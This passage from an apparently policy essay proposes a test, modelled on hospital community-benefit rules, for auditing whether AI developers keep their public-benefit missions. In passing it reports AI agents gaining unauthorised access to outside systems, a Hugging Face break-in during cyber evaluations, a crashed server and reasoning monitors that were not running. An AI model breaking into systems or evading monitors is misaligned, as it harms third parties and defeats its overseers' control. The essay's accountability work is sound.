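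Each of these views suits a different part of the problem, so they conflict less than they seem to. Duties work best for safety, where results are hard to see, and incremental benefit for grants, free products and health projects, which someone can count. The board is well placed to choose goals, as long as it does so publicly and someone else checks the results. A minimum spending requirement adds the least, though it could be a useful backstop for a company that can't show any other benefit.

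### Six parts, each answering a hospital failure

A test that combines these views could have six parts. This is a proposal, and no regulator or developer uses it yet.

The developer would start by breaking its mission into claims that could turn out to be false. Nobody has defined how much community benefit a hospital owes, and over ten years the IRS did not revoke a single exemption for providing too little. A mission to benefit humanity, or a motto, would leave an AI regulator in the same position. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as Ortutay notes, but nobody could say on what date or by what measure the company would have broken it. Even the five pillars in Anthropic's public benefit report describe a finished state of the world with no deadline. The table turns some of these promises into narrower claims, using real baselines and invented targets.

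| Promise | A claim that could turn out false | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone (Anthropic) | By 2028, half the women who get prenatal care at the Burkina Faso clinics give birth with a health worker present, and the share rises faster than at similar clinics | Under 30% in 2026, before correcting for incomplete records |
| Powerful AI can be developed without severe, irreversible harms (Anthropic) | No Anthropic model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in 2027 | At least one such case by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |
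| Artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (OpenAI) | In a 2027 trial in low-income countries, students who start one standard deviation below average gain at least 0.1 standard deviations from an OpenAI tutor | Classes without the tutor; similar students gained about 0.06 with Google's |

The developer would then publish each claim, with its indicator and baseline, before the period begins. Hospitals can wait to see which programmes did well before choosing which to report, and outsiders can't tell how many less successful ones they left out. AI companies can do better, as Google did when it registered its plan for the Sierra Leone trial in advance.

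When a developer has good reason to change an indicator, it should publish the old version, the new version and the reason, and report against both versions for a year. Otherwise outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, argues that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Even if the new policy is better, that doesn't help someone who joined because of the old one.

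The test would value gifts at what they cost the developer, the same rule that stops hospitals from using list prices to inflate their charity care. This rule is harder to apply to AI. A free account used at night, on chips that would otherwise sit idle, costs almost nothing extra to serve. When computing power is scarce, a free user may displace a paying one, and the developer gives up close to the full price. Cost still seems the better default, but a developer should be able to claim more if it can show that it turned paying customers away.

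The next step is to subtract what an ordinary rival does. Schedule H gives a nonprofit hospital full credit for Medicaid losses that for-profit hospitals also bear. Google is the obvious but imperfect comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque points out that all three companies start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives. If Google partly acts on that idea, subtracting its conduct will understate what a binding mission adds. Because there are so few rivals to compare, a range based on several of them would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

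An independent checker with access to the company's records would test the results. IRS reviewers never contact the hospitals they review, and in fiscal year 2023 they referred none for audit. AI developers' own assessments need checking at least as much as hospitals' do. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. According to TNW, it later realised it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, and raised the February rating from very low to low. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

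The company could pay for the check, as companies pay for financial audits, but an attorney general or another outside body should choose the checker. Giving the checker access may require new laws. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, including a lack of legal powers to access models and a lack of independent verification of safety claims.

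Finally, the penalties should start small. The IRS can revoke a hospital's exemption or leave it alone, so it leaves it alone. A graded scheme for AI developers might look like this:

- a fixed fine for a late or incomplete report
- a public explanation and a new plan for a missed target
- a fine based on revenue for a false figure or a broken safety duty
- a court order, such as removing directors, for repeated breaches

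A missed target should not lead to a fine, because a developer that could be fined for missing targets would set ones it was certain to meet. Taking away the company's legal form would be a poor punishment even for the worst conduct, because it would free the company from its mission, just as losing its tax exemption frees a hospital from its duties to poor patients.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for catastrophic risks. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, says governments should require developers of the most capable models to bring in external evaluators and to keep disclosing results, risks and incidents. The company wants civil penalties that depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A fine of 0.1% of Anthropic's own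 revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $33 million, which is enough for directors to notice but not too much for a regulator to impose.

### From $1 billion to $220 million

Suppose a developer announces that it gave away $1 billion last year. Of that, $400 million was cash and $600 million was free use of its product, valued at list price. Supplying that free use cost the developer $120 million, a fifth of the list price. A comparable rival with no binding mission gave away $300 million, also measured at cost.

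| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced giving | $1,000 million |
| Markup on the free product ($600 million − $120 million) | −$480 million |
| Giving at cost | $520 million |
| What the comparable rival gave | −$300 million |
| Increment | $220 million |

Less than a quarter of the announced sum is left. Correcting for list prices removes more of it than the comparison with the rival does, and an accountant could make that correction without knowing anything about AI.

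The comparison with the rival is less reliable. If the rival's $300 million was $100 million in cash and $200 million of free product at list price, with the same markup as the developer's, its gifts cost only $140 million, and the increment rises to $380 million. If the rival is half the developer's size, a fair comparison would count its $300 million as $600 million, and the increment becomes a shortfall of $80 million. The checker therefore has to measure both companies by the same rules and adjust for size before subtracting.

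The developer should also subtract any revenue its giveaways bring in from its total, as a hospital does on Schedule H. If some of the free users became paying customers and brought in $50 million, the increment would fall to $170 million, unless the rival's giveaways also brought in revenue.

Whichever figure remains still measures an input. To find out what effect the money had, the checker would have to go back to claims like those in the first table.

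### A duty that no sum can offset

Suppose the same developer has promised to complete certain safety tests before it releases a model. The tests would delay the release by two months and cost $2 billion in sales. If giving could make up for a broken promise, the developer could skip the tests, double its $220 million increment and still gain almost $1.8 billion. Most of the people exposed to the risk would not be the ones who received the grants.

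The checker should therefore report each safety duty separately, as kept or broken, and never combine it with the dollar total. Hospital law already treats debt collection this way, since a hospital must follow the limits on it no matter how much free care it gives.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy, contains a duty that would be fairly easy to check. OpenAI wrote the framework without safeguards for models with a "critical" level of dangerous capability, because it intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. By that September, OpenAI had rated its Astra model critical for cyber capabilities but still had not added the safeguards.

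A checker could confirm this from the dates on two documents. OpenAI's promise to consider only its mission in safety decisions is much harder to check, because whether it is kept depends on the directors' motives. The best duties for a test specify what the company will do and in what order.

The verdict should also cover what the company did next. OpenAI paused some training and testing as Astra approached the critical level. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow training in the meantime. It would be fair to record that OpenAI was late and then took steps to limit the damage, which is more informative than a single grade for the whole company.

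### What others have proposed

Several people have suggested better reporting, and their proposals would supply some of these parts.

OpenAI received one such suggestion before it reorganised. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025), which the company had set up, consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. It recommended public dashboards showing where grants went and what they achieved, and yearly reports covering "missteps" and changes of course. It also recommended "evidence-based assessments" of whether OpenAI was succeeding in its mission. The restructuring agreements include the yearly report but contain nothing about evidence of mission success. The commission did not specify who would do the assessing, which matters more than the format of the dashboard.

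The eight topics that Not For Private Gain wants in OpenAI's first report would mainly help outsiders check whether OpenAI meets its duties of conduct. It requests some specific documents, such as the contract language defining the safety committee's approval rights. It also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could meet these requests with documents it already has.

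*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harms to people other than its shareholders. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, notes that about 30% of the company's prospectus describes what could go wrong, almost entirely as a cost to shareholders. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of workers' skills. The proposed statement would cover, for example, whether the people who are supposed to check an AI's work have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

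The statement would fill a large gap, because Delaware law already requires a PBC to report on the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti suggests drawing on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, but it covers the whole industry. One case is a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, which comes from a 2021 report, before Anthropic sold any product. Another is a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material to help build ChatGPT. A statement about Anthropic would need to separate the harm its own models caused from the harm other companies caused, just as it should claim only its own share of the benefits.

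Züger and colleagues have the most detailed method for checking a single project. Their Impact-AI audit includes at least four interviews, two with a project's organisational lead and two with its technical lead, covering 68 topics and 218 questions. Auditors also collect funding and technical documents and talk to independent experts in the field. They ask for the project's *theory of change*, an account of how its activities should lead to the intended result. Having to supply this account would make it difficult for a developer to stay vague about how its work should achieve that result.

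The method has limits as an enforcement tool. The project's owners must agree to take part, and most of the answers come from people who have a reason to defend the project. Auditors interview users or other affected people only if they think a case needs it. Züger and colleagues rate projects against criteria but offer no labels or legal compliance checks. Their audit would be a good way to write the claims, but someone would still have to test them against a comparison group.

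Under the oldest proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), AI companies would sign a commitment to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The rate would rise in steps, like an income tax, as a company's profit grew relative to the world's total output.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
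| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion ($24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of about $488 billion. This promise would have been cheap in 2019. For a company with a 1% chance of making such profits and then paying the same amount every year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015 alone.

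The formula is a good model for a commitment that outsiders can check, because two people with the same accounts would get the same answer. Anthropic's formula for adding shares to its Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, can be read in two ways and leaves the decision to the board. The clause would raise little today, however. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit and only 1% of the next trillion or so. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would use contract loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying. They hope careful drafting would prevent some of this, but admit that the clause alone probably couldn't stop a company determined to break its word.

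### Objections to measuring benefit

The most common objection is that companies game targets. A developer with a target for finding security flaws, for example, could find thousands of trivial ones. One reply is to measure outcomes, which are harder to fake, and to pair each indicator with another that would get worse if the company cheated. The number of flaws found could be paired with the share that maintainers fix within six months. The checker could also examine a random sample of projects, so that the company couldn't put all its effort into a few showpieces.

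That reply deals with crude gaming but not with a company that chooses easy claims. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to choose some of the claims. Bennett and Claassen, in *Taming the Corporate Leviathan*, argue that a company with a social purpose needs to be accountable to the public for it, which makes the purpose a political matter. They concede that this is difficult to do without corruption and inefficiency. A modest version would let an attorney general choose a few of OpenAI's claims each year, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a few of Anthropic's. The Trust is the weaker choice because it also helps choose Anthropic's board.

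Even when a benefit is many years away, the developer can set out the steps towards it and put a date on each one. A drug that Claude helps to design this year, for example, might not reach patients until the late 2030s. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. A developer that promised to help get 20 drugs into trials by 2029 could expect about two approvals eventually, and outsiders could check the number in trials long before then. This only works where people understand the steps and know roughly how often each one succeeds, which rules out claims about the distant future, such as a civilisation that handles powerful AI wisely. A developer may be right to care about that, but it shouldn't get credit for it in a yearly report.

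Nobody can count the disasters a safety team has prevented, but a checker can find out whether safeguards were in place and working. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A checker who had asked in June what share of test runs had a monitor might have found the gap a month before the attack became public.

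Near misses are useful evidence too. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. A checker with access to those records could have questioned both decisions at the time.

A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so a regulator that punished every reported incident would give companies a reason to stop looking. Penalties should therefore fall mainly on hiding or ignoring incidents, and the checker should report how much of the company's activity was monitored alongside the number of incidents found. With those precautions, incident counts can be used to check a company's conduct. They don't measure how much harm the company prevented, so the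 checker should leave that figure blank in the report instead of guessing.

A developer has good reasons not to publish an unfixed security flaw, a method for making a pathogen or the design of its next model. Those reasons justify limiting who sees the information and when, but they are a weak objection to outside checks, because a checker can read a document without publishing it. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors already cover secure on-site workspace, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication delays. Since the company accepts these arrangements for safety research, it would struggle to argue that nobody may see how many people used its free health tools. The public would still have to trust the checker, which is another reason the company shouldn't choose who does the checking.

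The final objection is that regulators lack the expertise. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, writes that even at its best the government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) similarly says that state attorneys general, usually the only people able to enforce a nonprofit's duties, are "too busy and understaffed" to do so.

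Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, who would agree on technical and ethical standards and police themselves. A licence might give an engineer more confidence to refuse an order to skip a test. However, an engineer whose pay and shares depend on the company is not independent of it, so licensing could support an outside check but not replace one.

States can also hire experts. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to protect residents from harm by AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). California's agreement with OpenAI lets its attorney general retain experts at the nonprofit's expense. Much of the test does not need AI experts. An accountant can convert list prices to costs, a statistician can compare clinics with and without a dashboard, and a lawyer can check whether a company updated a policy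 before or after a certain date.

The objection is strongest for the judgements in between, such as whether a safeguard would hold against a model that is trying to get around it. The people who can answer that mostly work for the developers or for a few small research groups. A regulator would have to pay enough to attract some of them, or make the companies cover the cost. Otherwise it could end up understaffed, like the IRS division that audits hospitals, which has lost about a third of its staff.
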